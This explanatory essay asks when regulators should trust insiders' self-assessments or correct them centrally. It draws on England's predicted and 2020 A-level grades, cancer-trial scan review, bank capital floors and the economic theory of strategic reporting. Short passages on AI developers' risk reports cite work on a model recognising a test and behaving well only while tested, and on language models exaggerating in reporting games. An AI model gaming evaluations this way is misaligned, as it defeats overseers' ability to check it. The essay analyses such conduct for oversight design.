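# When to Trust Developers' Own Assessments and When to Impose Central Statistical Correction

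## What self-assessment and central correction are

Self-assessment is an estimate that people or organisations give of their own work, such as a school's grades for its students, a bank's figure for the risk in its loans, or a software company's account of what its product can do. Central correction is an adjustment that an outside body, usually a regulator, makes to such estimates before anyone relies on them. Regulators need both because the people closest to the work tend to know most about it but also tend to gain from a good result.

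England faced this problem on a national scale in 2020. In March, the government cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19, including A levels, which students sit at about 18 and which universities use to select them. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students within each grade. Ofqual (2020) reported in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* that the schools' grades would have raised the share of A*, the top A level grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual did not trust these grades and replaced them with ones calculated by a statistical formula, but students eventually received whichever of the two was higher (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

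Teachers could have produced that jump without cheating. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed afterwards said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. They knew that every year some students have a bad day, but they did not allow for that in the grades. The grades were far too high overall, even though each one was easy to defend individually.

In this example the school is the *insider*, the person or organisation that produces, teaches, treats or sells the thing under assessment. Ofqual is the *central assessor*, the outside body with the power to accept, check, adjust or replace what insiders report. *Stakes* are what the insider gains or loses from the result, whether money or something else. Ofqual reviewed teachers' estimates for the 2011 GCSE in English, an exam students take at about 16, and found that of three grade thresholds, the estimates were furthest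 above the actual results at grade C. It thought the stakes were a likely reason, since a C mattered a lot to the student and also counted in the government's measures of the school. But many students were also close to that grade, so the stakes probably do not explain the whole excess.

Errors in self-assessment come in two kinds, and a simple sum separates them:

reported value = true value + bias + noise

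*Bias* is error that goes in one direction on average, such as grades that are half a grade too high. *Noise* is error that scatters in both directions. In an average over a thousand students, the noise mostly cancels out but the full bias remains. A national figure like 13.9% can therefore reveal a bias, but it barely helps identify which students have the wrong grade.

Bias can also come from the question insiders are asked. Schools predict grades for applicants to British universities through UCAS, the national application service. UCAS's *Predicted grades* defines a prediction as the grade the school believes the applicant is likely to achieve "in positive circumstances". Teachers who follow that definition will predict too high on average, because circumstances are not always positive. In a 2021 literature review, Ofqual separated teachers' predictions of future performance from their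 assessments of what students can do now. The distinction matters because changes after the judgment can make a prediction wrong, but not an assessment of current ability.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

*Absolute accuracy* is how close self-assessments come to the true values. *Relative accuracy* is how well they put cases in the right order, even if all of them are too high or too low. Ofqual illustrated the difference with an imaginary teacher and six students. (U, for unclassified, is a fail.)

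| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's estimate | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
| Grade achieved | A | B | C | D | E | U |

Every estimate is one grade too high, so the teacher scores 0.0 for absolute accuracy. The estimates still rank the students correctly, so relative accuracy is 1.0. In the sum above, the error is all bias and no noise, and anyone who learns the size of the bias can correct every estimate by lowering it one grade.

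Now suppose the teacher had mixed up students 3 and 4, giving the C student a C and the D student a B. Moving everyone down a grade would leave both grades wrong, and the central assessor couldn't tell from the list. A formula can shift all the grades up or down, but to reorder the students the assessor needs new information about each of them, which the insider has and the assessor lacks. Central correction therefore depends on the insider putting the students in the right order.

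Real lists are messier, partly because the scale has a maximum. If a seventh student's true grade is A*, the teacher cannot go any higher, so this student and student 1 now share a grade. A formula can lower just one of them only if the two are ranked, which is why teachers were also asked to rank students within each grade. Ofqual explained that this ranking allows an adjustment to treat borderline, middling and strong grade C students differently instead of moving everyone on a C together.

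A ranking also shows who should get the best grades in a class, but not how many of those grades there should be. Ofqual estimated that number from each school's past results and from how this year's students had done in earlier exams or tests, which works badly for a school having an unusually good year. Even perfect rankings from two schools do not show whether the best student in one is better than the best in the other. That would matter less if all schools were equally generous, because Ofqual could then apply the same deduction to all of them. But it found that some were more generous than others, so a flat deduction would have punished students whose teachers had been strict.

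To explain why people rank students better than they grade them, Ofqual drew on the psychologist Donald Laming, who argued that every judgement is a comparison, and that people compare two concrete things more accurately than they compare a concrete thing with an abstract one. A teacher ranking two students in the same class is comparing concrete things, while a teacher grading a student is comparing that student with an abstraction such as "a grade C performance", which each teacher has built from different past students.

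### What a central assessor can do

The lightest response is to accept the self-assessment, as a doctor does when writing down how much a patient reports drinking. The assessor can instead require evidence, such as the payslips a landlord requests along with a tenant's stated income. Evidence helps less when the insider chooses what to hand over.

An *audit* checks a sample of self-assessments and attaches consequences to errors. Trams without ticket barriers work this way. Most passengers don't meet an inspector on a given day, but the risk of a fine is meant to make them buy a ticket.

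*Statistical correction* adjusts self-assessments with a formula that the assessor estimates from data on many insiders or on past results. For example, a homeowner whose builder has overrun by a third on every previous job might add a third to the next quote. A floor is a cruder method that sets a minimum. A walking club might let its leaders estimate how long each route will take but never publish a time shorter than one hour per five kilometres.

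*Re-measurement*, the strongest response, means measuring the thing again by a standard procedure that the insider doesn't control. Airlines do this when they weigh every suitcase at the desk, whatever the passenger says it weighs.

The order from light to heavy is only rough. A floor changes only the estimates below it, whereas a formula may change all of them, so a low floor can interfere less than a mild formula. Heavier correction is not always more accurate. Re-measurement removes the insider's bias, but it can also discard the insider's knowledge, and it takes money and time. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)*, make both complaints about the central re-reading of cancer scans. They work for the drug company Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which pay for such re-reading, but the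 complaints are reasonable.

### Five settings and what counts as the truth

Judging whether an insider is biased requires a true value to compare their assessment with. The quality of that value varies widely across the settings where researchers have studied self-assessment.

**A levels and university applications.** Teachers predict each applicant's grades before the exams, and universities use the predictions in deciding whom to offer a place. The predictions can later be checked against the grades students achieve, which UCAS explains that universities see before making a final decision. Exam grades are noisy, since a paper may suit one student better than another of equal ability, but they are a good check because they arrive soon, cover almost everyone, and are outside the teacher's control. In 2020 there were no exam results to check against, and Ofqual wrote "We will never know"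 about students who believed they would have done better in the exams.

**Tumour scans in drug trials.** Doctors running a cancer trial read their patients' scans to judge whether tumours have shrunk or grown. Trials use these readings to calculate two common measures. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount for a minimum time. Progression-free survival is the time from a patient's random assignment to a treatment until the tumour grows by a defined amount or the patient dies.

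A doctor who is equally strict or lenient with every patient does limited harm, because the trial compares two groups. The greater danger is bias that differs between the groups. Lian and colleagues describe how a doctor who knows which patients are on the new drug may unintentionally delay declaring that their tumours have grown. The opposite can also happen, when a doctor takes a patient off the new drug early to spare them side effects.

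The FDA, the US drug regulator, generally wants central reviewers who do not know the treatment to verify doctors' readings. It will also consider an audit of a random sample, with a full re-reading if the audit cannot rule out bias. But central readings are also judgements. In the trials that Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) examined in *Setting the standard*, two radiologists read each case and a third settled their disagreements on key points, such as the date of progression. *Setting the standard* also notes that two competent readers can disagree without either being wrong, for instance when they pick different tumours to measure. A disagreement between doctor and reviewer therefore does not by itself prove that the doctor made a mistake. The date of death is more reliable, and the FDA considers its measurement free of bias, but it takes longer to collect, and later treatments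 can obscure the drug's effect on survival.

Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans, and they let some banks estimate that risk with their own models. Capital is funding, such as shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% counts as €100 million of risk-weighted assets. If the bank's model halves the weight, the bank needs half as much capital for that loan.

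The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), a set of international standards agreed by bank supervisors, states that banks' own models should measure risk more accurately than the supervisors' standard method, but that banks have an incentive to produce low estimates. The committee's compromise included a floor: a bank's modelled total may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

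Countries have since taken different approaches. The PRA, the UK's bank supervisor, introduces a floor in *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) and also requires banks to apply for permission to use their own models. US regulators proposed in March 2026 to replace the largest banks' internal models in this calculation with standardised methods, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that the US had rejected the floor, which left the EU with difficult decisions.

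Later losses show how accurate a bank's risk model was. But capital exists to cover unexpected losses, which are rare, so a model that is far too optimistic can look fine for years. The Basel Committee concluded that reliable modelling is impossible for types of loan that seldom default.

A rating agency gives a bond a letter grade for the chance that the borrower will repay, and the borrower, who wants a high grade, usually pays the agency's fee. The agency does not issue the bond, so it is not strictly an insider, but the fee gives it some of an insider's stakes. The accuracy of its ratings can be judged only by how often borrowers default across groups of bonds. If a rating implied a 1% chance of default, a single default would not refute it, but fifty defaults among a thousand such bonds very nearly would.

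**AI developers' capability and risk reports.** Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on what a new model can do and how likely it is to cause serious harm. They run many of the tests themselves, and they also sell the model. Others can check a test score fairly easily by running the same test, but they can't check a forecast of what the next model will be able to do until that model arrives.

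Many claims about risk cannot be checked this way. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model causes a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 10,000, and the real chance is 1 in 100. The year will still pass without a catastrophe 99 times out of 100, almost as often as if the developer were right, so a quiet year is little evidence of which figure is right. Statistical correction is not possible either, because its formula has to be estimated from past results. Ofqual lacked exam results for 2020, but it had results from earlier years and could test its formulas on those from 2019. There is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes. A central assessor who doubts such a claim can examine the developer's reasoning and tests, or repeat the tests, but cannot compare the estimate with outcomes.

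## Theory: when a biased insider still beats an outside estimate

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a plumber's quotes are always £50 too low, while a website's estimates for the same jobs are right on average but usually off by about £300 either way. The plumber's quote is the better guide, and adding £50 to it gives the exact cost. A central assessor has a harder choice, because insiders differ from each other and may change what they report once they know about the correction.

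### Adding up the errors

A common way to compare estimates is to average their squared errors, which counts both bias and noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman says in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that the two are equivalent in the mathematics of accuracy.

Insiders do not all have the same bias, so the model needs a number for how much they differ. It has four quantities, all in the same unit, such as grades:

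- *m* is the average bias across all insiders.
- *t* is how far individual insiders' biases typically lie from that average.
- *s* is the noise, the typical scatter of one insider's errors from case to case.
- *v* is the typical error of an outside estimate that is right on average.

The squares of *t*, *s* and *v* are variances, and variances of unrelated errors add. Suppose teachers are half a grade too generous on average (m = 0.5), their noise is 0.8 of a grade, and a formula using earlier test results has a typical error of one grade. The table gives the expected squared error when teachers are similarly generous and when their generosity differs a lot.

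| What the assessor uses | Expected squared error | t = 0.3 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-assessment | m² + t² + s² | 0.98 | 1.70 |
| Self-assessment minus the average bias | t² + s² | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Outside estimate | v² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weighted mix of the last two | 1 / (1/(t² + s²) + 1/v²) | 0.42 | 0.59 |

When teachers are similar, even their raw grades narrowly beat the formula, and subtracting half a grade makes them clearly better. When teachers differ, the same subtraction still removes 0.25, but it removes none of the 0.81 that comes from the differences between them. A teacher who was 0.4 of a grade too strict becomes 0.9 too strict. With these figures, the corrected grades beat the formula only when *t* is below 0.6.

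Kahneman and his co-authors call such differences "level noise". *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of some judges sentencing bank robbers more harshly than others do. For a defendant facing a harsh judge, though, this is a bias, and the average sentence across all judges doesn't show how harsh that judge is.

The last row of the table is the best argument against relying on either source alone. The best mix weights each source by one divided by its error variance. With t = 0.3, the teacher's corrected grade gets 58% of the weight. With t = 0.9, the formula is the better single source, but the teacher's corrected grade still gets 41% of the weight, and including it cuts the expected squared error from 1.00 to 0.59. Replacing self-assessments with a more accurate source can therefore still discard useful information.

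All this assumes that the assessor knows *m*, but in practice it has to estimate *m* from past cases where both the self-assessment and the true value are available. With *n* such pairs, each from a different insider, using the estimate adds about (t² + s²)/n to the expected squared error. In the first example, ten pairs raise the error after correction from 0.73 to 0.80. Three pairs raise it to 0.97, which is hardly better than leaving the grades uncorrected. If the average bias were only a tenth of a grade, the assessor would need more than 73 pairs before subtracting the estimate reduced the expected squared error.

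A thousand pairs from four schools are much less useful than a thousand pairs from a thousand schools. The noise averages out either way, but four schools may all happen to be generous. With t = 0.9, using only four schools adds about 0.20 to the expected squared error.

A long record on one insider is more useful for correcting their estimates, because it shows their own bias as well as the average. Ten past pairs from the same teacher would reduce the expected squared error to about 0.70, whatever the value of *t*. This requires the teacher's bias to stay the same, and teachers who know about the correction have a reason to change theirs.

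### Advice, delegation and being ignored

The standard model of an insider who chooses what to report comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Economists call it a model of *cheap talk*, meaning reports that the insider can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. In its simplest version, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the insider knows it exactly. The assessor chooses a figure and wants it to be as close as possible to the true value, while the insider wants it to be higher than the true value by a fixed bias, say 0.1. Both know the size of the bias, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen figure and the one they want.

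The insider cannot credibly report a precise number here. If the assessor believed such reports, an insider who knew the truth was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the assessor deducted 0.1, the insider would say 0.7. But the insider can still credibly say whether the truth is "low" or "high", if the categories have the right widths.

At a bias of 0.1, "low" has to mean 0 to 0.3 and "high" 0.3 to 1. The assessor responds with the middle of the category, 0.15 or 0.65. An insider who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 wants a figure of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. An insider who knows that it is 0.2 wants 0.3, and so prefers 0.15 to 0.65. Nobody gains by lying, because the only available exaggeration, saying "high" when the truth is "low", is too big. The assessor's expected loss is 0.031.

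Finer categories are possible only when the bias is smaller. Each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so two categories fit only if the bias is below 1/4, and three only if it is below 1/12. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that equilibria with such categories exist, but they supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

The assessor could instead let the insider decide. The figure is then always 0.1 too high, which gives a loss of 0.010, compared with 0.083 for ignoring the insider and always choosing 0.5. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating to a better-informed insider beats asking for advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the assessor's uncertainty. An insider who decides has no reason to be vague, so the assessor accepts a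 small known error in exchange for all of the insider's information.

An assessor who knows only that the truth lies between 0 and 1 does better by delegating to the insider than by ignoring them if the insider's bias is below about 0.29, where the squared bias reaches 0.083. The threshold is lower for an assessor who knows more. One with an outside estimate whose error variance is 0.005 should use that estimate even if the insider's bias is only 0.1, because the squared bias of 0.01 is larger than the error variance.

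A limit improves on full delegation. Suppose the assessor accepts any figure up to 0.9. Insiders who know the truth is below 0.8 still get the figure they want, and the rest all report 0.9, the middle of the range from 0.8 to 1. The loss falls to 0.0087. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) sets out this result, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. With the best limit (1 minus the bias), delegation beats ignoring the insider at any bias below 0.5.

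| Insider's bias | Insider decides | Insider decides up to a limit | Insider only advises | Assessor ignores insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The Basel Committee's floor on banks' modelled risk is a limit of this type, but it sets a minimum instead of a maximum because banks want low figures. It also brings in some outside information, because it moves with the supervisors' standard method.

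Delegation works only if the assessor keeps its promise to accept the insider's recommendation. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that in this kind of model any disagreement between the two makes the assessor want to override it. If an insider who always adds 0.1 reports 0.6, the assessor would like to choose 0.5. Insiders who expect this go back to being vague. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually hurts the assessor unless the conflict is extreme. A regulator that calls self-assessments final but later adjusts the suspicious ones may therefore get the results in the advice column.

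Even those results are a best case. *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that every cheap-talk model also has an equilibrium in which the insider says nothing useful and the assessor doesn't listen. Neither can improve on this by changing alone, because careful advice is pointless if the assessor ignores it.

### How deductions invite inflation

Subtracting the average bias in the first example reduced the error from 0.98 to 0.73, but only because teachers kept predicting as before. Suppose universities start taking half a grade off every prediction. A teacher who had been predicting accurately now sees her students lose places to students of more generous teachers. Even if she wants no unfair advantage for them, she can only get them judged fairly by adding half a grade to her predictions.

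*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows how insiders and assessors can reach a stable equilibrium when exaggeration has a downside, such as the risk of a penalty. Almost every insider exaggerates, and the assessor expects it and adjusts. An insider who told the truth would look worse than they are, because the assessor would still deduct for exaggeration. Insiders therefore exaggerate and accept the downside, even though on average they deceive nobody.

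Suppose, in Kartik's model, that the scale again runs from 0 to 1, the bias is 0.1, and a false report lowers the insider's payoff by a quarter of the square of the exaggeration. Insiders whose true value is below about 0.62 then each report a different inflated figure, so the assessor can work back to the truth. Everyone above that claims the maximum of 1. The assessor's expected loss is about 0.0045, less than half the loss from letting the insider decide. If the reduction in payoff is four times as large, only those above about 0.86 claim the maximum. Kartik found that once the reduction is this large, advice beats unlimited delegation whatever the bias, which reverses Dessein's result.

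Corrected reports can be accurate even when every raw report is inflated. They lose accuracy mostly at the top of the scale, where insiders cannot exaggerate any further. The correction also has to match the current amount of exaggeration. A formula that the assessor estimated before announcing the deduction reflects the old amount.

Deducting the same amount from every insider's estimate gives each insider little reason to avoid inflating it. If the deduction equals the average bias of 1,000 schools, a school that adds a whole grade to every prediction raises next year's deduction by only a thousandth of a grade for every school. If the deduction depends on each school's own record, a school that inflates its predictions this year faces a larger deduction next year. But a single school's record is shorter and noisier than the pooled record, so the assessor estimates the bias somewhat less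 precisely.

Some advisers exaggerate so consistently that subtracting a fixed amount corrects their reports very well. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight large language models in the insider's role in the cheap-talk game. They told each model the true value, its bias and the payoffs, and asked it to send a message. At the largest bias, 0.12, theory predicts that a message can reveal at most which of two ranges the true value falls in, but the models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true value almost exactly.

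Each game lasted only one round, however, so the models never had a chance to see a deduction and respond to it. Some of them could also play strategically with a little help. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many categories the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages. Schools and banks report to the same assessor repeatedly, so they have much more opportunity to learn which reports benefit them.

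### Penalties and rewards for accuracy

An audit makes exaggeration costly. The simplest condition for it to deter a misreport is:

probability of an audit × penalty ≥ gain from misreporting

If a false report is worth €100,000 to an insider and one report in ten gets an audit that always finds the problem, the penalty must be at least €1 million to deter it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a version in which an insider who is caught also loses the gain, so a penalty of €900,000 is enough.

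Audits also miss some false reports. If this one finds only half of those it examines, the chance of detection falls to 5% and the necessary penalty rises to €1.9 million. The law may not allow a penalty that large. With a maximum penalty of €300,000, the insider stands to lose €400,000 in total, so the chance of detection has to be at least 25%. An auditor who misses half the false reports would then have to check at least half of all reports.

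The penalty should also grow with the size of the misreport. Under a flat fine, an insider who has decided to exaggerate may as well exaggerate a lot. In Kartik's model, each further increase in exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last, which keeps most reports distinct enough for the assessor to interpret.

Noise makes it harder to penalise the right people. If a teacher has no bias but her noise is 0.8 of a grade, and her errors follow a bell curve, about 21% of her grades will be off by more than one grade. An auditor who fines every such miss will often fine her even though she is unbiased. Over a class of 25, however, the noise in her average error is only 0.16 of a grade. An average that is half a grade too high would be about three times the typical chance error and therefore good evidence of bias, though it would not show whether she was trying to gain from it.

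*Proper scoring rules* reward accuracy directly. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, but 0.25 from saying 90%.

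Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%, so a rule that looks fair can reward exaggeration.

Even under a proper scoring rule, an insider with other stakes in the forecast can have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a company pays a penalty of €1 million times its Brier score, but earns €1,000 in extra sales for each percentage point it adds to its forecast. Its best choice is to add five points, which raises its expected penalty by €2,500 and brings in €5,000. A larger penalty would shrink the exaggeration but not remove it, because under this rule a small enough exaggeration adds almost nothing to the expected penalty.

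Scoring also needs an observable outcome, and even then it barely deters lies about rare events. If the AI developer that reported a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe privately believed the chance was 1 in 100, and its penalty were €1 million times its Brier score, lying would raise its expected penalty by €98. Higher stakes would help in theory, but the developer would owe most of the penalty after a catastrophe, when it might no longer exist.

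### What happens when the assumptions fail

**Independent errors.** The mix in the first table had an expected squared error of only 0.42 because the teacher's and the formula's errors were unrelated. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best mix would have an expected squared error of about 0.63. At a correlation of about 0.85, it would be no better than the teacher's corrected grades alone. Errors are likely to be correlated whenever both sources use the same evidence. For example, a blurred scan can lead the trial's doctor and the central reviewer to make the same mistake.

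*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI developers' internal evaluations tend to be insufficient because developers do not fully understand the external risks of their systems and have commercial incentives to judge their precautions sufficient. Outside auditors bring different expertise and can guard against groupthink. In the model's terms, an auditor who is no more accurate than the developer is still worth having if the two make different mistakes. An auditor who only reruns the developer's tests on the risks the developer chose will miss many of the same problems.

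The first example assumes that the outside formula is unbiased. If the formula were half a grade too high on average, its expected squared error would be 1.25 instead of 1.00, and the raw grades of similar teachers would then be clearly more accurate.

An outside test of an AI model may be biased, because a model that recognises the test may behave well during it and badly afterwards. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a well-designed evaluation as one that the AI can't tell apart from real use. The developer's own tests can be biased in the same way, so both estimates may be too favourable, and averaging them would not correct the bias.

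The cheap-talk model assumes that the insider already knows the truth, but real insiders also decide what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) models an expert who chooses what to investigate. When this expert also makes the decision, he learns which action is best for himself and takes it. A developer whose own assessment is final has a similar reason to study the questions that matter for its product and leave other risks alone. The resulting gaps may be a bigger loss to the assessor than a known bias in the developer's answers.

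Insiders' efforts to look better can also change what is being assessed. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors cannot see these cuts, but they know that managers have a reason to make them, so they discount the reported profits and value the firm correctly on average. Managers make the cuts anyway, because investors will apply the discount whether or not a particular firm has made them.

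The harm can be large even when managers care only a little about the share price. Suppose investors want a 10% return and treat half of any unexpected profit as permanent, and a manager plans to sell a tenth of her shares this year. In Stein's model, she would give up as much as €1.83 of next year's profit to report one more euro now, even though giving up more than €1.10 makes the firm poorer. Investors correct for this by discounting the reported profit, but their correction doesn't recover the money the firm has lost.

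## Forecasts checked against results: teachers' grade predictions

Students in England usually apply to university about six months before their A-level exams. Teachers therefore predict a grade for each subject, and the school sends the predictions with the application. Students choose up to five courses with these grades in mind. Universities then make offers, nearly all conditional on the exam results, and each student picks a first choice and usually a back-up with lower requirements. In August the universities see the actual grades and decide whom to accept.

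A student can miss out on an offer because of a low prediction, but universities often accept students who fall short of a high one. UCAS's *A fixed effects approach to investigating firm choice acceptance* covers 133,170 applicants from 2023. Of those who matched or beat their predictions, 96% got into their first choice. Among those who fell short by one grade in total across three A levels, 88% still got in, as did 74% of those two grades short and 57% of those three short. The sample leaves out courses that accepted everyone, so the true rates were somewhat higher. If a course asks for AAA, a student heading for AAB may get no offer with an honest prediction, but has a good chance of a place if the teacher predicts AAA.

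The teacher risks even less than the student from an inaccurate prediction. UCAS now sends schools reports on their past predictions, but it does not share these reports with universities or intend them to be used to hold schools to account.

The risk to students may be growing. Times Higher Education's *Top universities ‘reaching the limit’ in ‘harsh year’ for students* (2026) reported that universities with high entry requirements had become more selective "at the last minute". FE Week's *A-level results 2026* (2026) reported that the share of students going to a back-up choice rose from 11.6% to 13.6% in a year.

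### How often the predictions are right

The best-known figure comes from *Predicted grades: accuracy and impact* (2016), a report by the economist Gill Wyness for a lecturers' union. She compared predicted and achieved grades for 858,835 applicants from 2013 to 2015, giving each grade points, from 6 for an A* to 1 for an E, and adding up each applicant's best three. Only 16% achieved exactly the total their teachers had predicted. The prediction was too high for 75% and too low for 9%.

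Mary Curnock Cook, then chief executive of UCAS, objected that this did not mean only 16% of predicted grades were right. She said in Times Higher Education's *Report urges change to UK’s ‘inaccurate’ predicted grades system* (2016) that the figure counts students with "no net deviation" across three results. Six imaginary students, all predicted BBB, show how much difference that makes.

| Student | Achieved | Single grades right | Total right? |
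|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BBB | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | BBC | 2 | No |
| 3 | BBC | 2 | No |
| 4 | BCC | 1 | No |
| 5 | BCC | 1 | No |
| 6 | CCC | 0 | No |

Half of the 18 single grades are right, but only one total in six is.

Her objection is correct, but it does not make the predictions look much better, because a total can also be right when the errors in it cancel out. A student predicted BBB who gets A*CC has no net deviation but three wrong predictions. UCAS's *Investigating the accuracy of predicted A level grades* (2013) gives the full spread of errors in 177,094 single predictions for 2010. If each student's three errors were independent draws from that spread, about 7% of students would have three correct predictions and another 10% would have errors that cancelled out. The combined 17% is very close to what Wyness found.

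According to Ofqual's summary of earlier studies, teachers predicted about half of individual grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. More recent predictions for university applications have been less accurate. Leckie and Maragkou (2023), in *Student Sociodemographic and School Type Differences in Teacher-Predicted vs. Achieved Grades*, analysed 465,723 predictions for the 2019 exams, the last before the pandemic. The table compares their results with those for earlier years and for GCSE forecasts that teachers sent to an exam board, which Lee and Walter (2020) describe in *Equality impact assessment*, a review for Ofqual.

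| Exams | Prediction went to | Right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A levels, 2009 | Universities | 52% | 42% | 7% |
| A levels, 2010 | Universities | 42% | 48% | 11% |
| GCSEs, 2014 | Exam board | 43% | 42% | 14% |
| A levels, 2019 | Universities | 32% | 61% | 8% |

Part of the decline comes from changes in what was counted. The A* grade, introduced in 2010, gave teachers another grade that they could predict wrongly. The 2010 sample also left out students who failed, whose predictions must all have been too high, while the 2019 data include them. But applicants also fell further short of their predictions on average, by 1.7 grades across three A levels in Wyness's sample and by about 2.5 in 2019. A typical student who achieved BBB in 2019 had been predicted AAB or AAA.

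Newer figures show little improvement. In 2023 only about 5% of 18-year-old applicants from England with three predicted A levels beat their predictions, according to a UCAS briefing, although results came slightly closer to predictions in 2024. In 2025 about half of UK 18-year-old applicants were predicted AAA or better, but 26% of accepted applicants achieved those grades. The true gap is probably larger, because the 26% figure excludes applicants who did not get a place.

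### How much a correction could fix

Teachers predict the order of students' results better than the grades themselves. Ofqual found correlations between predicted and achieved grades of 0.76 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that achieved grades could be calculated exactly from the predictions. The order within a school matters more for a central correction, but there is less evidence about it. Lee and Walter cite a 1997 study in which three-quarters of the correlations within schools were above 0.75 in A-level biology, English and French, but in sociology 72% were below 0.75. They found no research that tested teachers' rankings directly.

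The 2019 data allow a rough estimate of what a deduction would achieve. Predictions were 0.84 of a grade too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 grades, so the squared bias was 0.71 and the variance 1.10. Subtracting 0.84 of a grade from every prediction would remove 39% of the expected squared error, provided that teachers did not respond by predicting higher.

A separate deduction for each school would have a limited effect. In a 2025 analysis of 106,940 applicants from the same exam year, UCAS found that 19% of the variation in the gap between predicted and achieved totals lay between schools. The other 81% lay between students at the same school, and a school-wide deduction cannot correct for that. Some schools are still more generous than others. After UCAS allowed for differences in their students, a school at the 80th percentile of generosity overpredicted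 by 0.71 of a grade more across three A levels than one at the 20th.

### Background and school type

Teachers overpredict more for disadvantaged students. In the 2019 data, predictions were 1.01 grades per subject too high for students from the most deprived areas and 0.72 too high for those from the least deprived. Overprediction was also larger for Black students (1.07) and Asian students (1.00) than for white students (0.77).

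Some of this is because the scale stops at A*, so any group with better results will seem to have more accurate teachers. When Leckie and Maragkou compared students with similar GCSE results, A-level subjects and university applications, the difference between the most and least deprived areas shrank from 0.29 of a grade to 0.17.

Predictions from independent (fee-charging) schools had the smallest average error of the main school types, 0.72 of a grade, because so many of their students get top grades. After a full set of adjustments, their average error was 0.90 of a grade, the largest of any type. Predictions were equally generous for girls and boys overall, but among comparable students they were 0.15 of a grade more generous for girls.

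Wyness found an exception among high-attaining students. Among applicants who achieved AAB or better, predictions were too low for 23.7% of the most disadvantaged and 20.3% of the least disadvantaged. The difference fell to about one percentage point after she controlled for school type, ethnicity, gender and year. Low predictions may matter a great deal to the students who get them, since high achievers whose predictions were too low were 8.7 percentage points less likely to apply to a university in the most selective third than those with accurate predictions.

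UCAS looked for the same exception in its 2025 analysis and did not find it. The two studies may disagree because they define high attainers differently. UCAS used GCSE results, which teachers already knew when they made their predictions, while Wyness used the A-level grades that students went on to achieve. Suppose two students both get AAB, but the poorer one had weaker GCSEs. A teacher who relies on GCSEs will have predicted lower grades for the poorer student, even without any prejudice about poverty. A group chosen by final results includes students who did better than their earlier records suggested, and poorer high achievers may be more likely to be among them. If this explanation is right, those students still lose the same opportunities, but training teachers to avoid class bias would not help much.

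The studies disagree about other groups too:

- **Ethnicity.** In a study of 1991 predictions, the differences between ethnic groups disappeared after adjustment for attainment and other factors. In Wyness's data and both analyses of 2019 they shrank or changed but did not disappear.
- **Gender.** The 1991 study found that teachers overpredicted less for girls than for comparable boys, the opposite of the 2019 result.
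- **School type.** UCAS found no clear difference between independent schools and academies, which are state-funded, once it had adjusted for other factors. It agreed with Leckie and Maragkou that sixth-form colleges, which teach only students over 16, overpredict least.

Leckie and Maragkou suggest that these colleges, which are much larger than most schools, may do more internal checks on predictions, and that their teachers may feel less personal pressure to be generous.

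### Mistakes or deliberate optimism?

Teachers may be bad at forecasting exam results, or they may be predicting how students would do on a good day, as UCAS asks when it defines predicted grades in terms of "positive circumstances". In 2023 UCAS also advised teachers to predict "aspirational but achievable" grades, on the grounds that ambitious predictions can motivate students.

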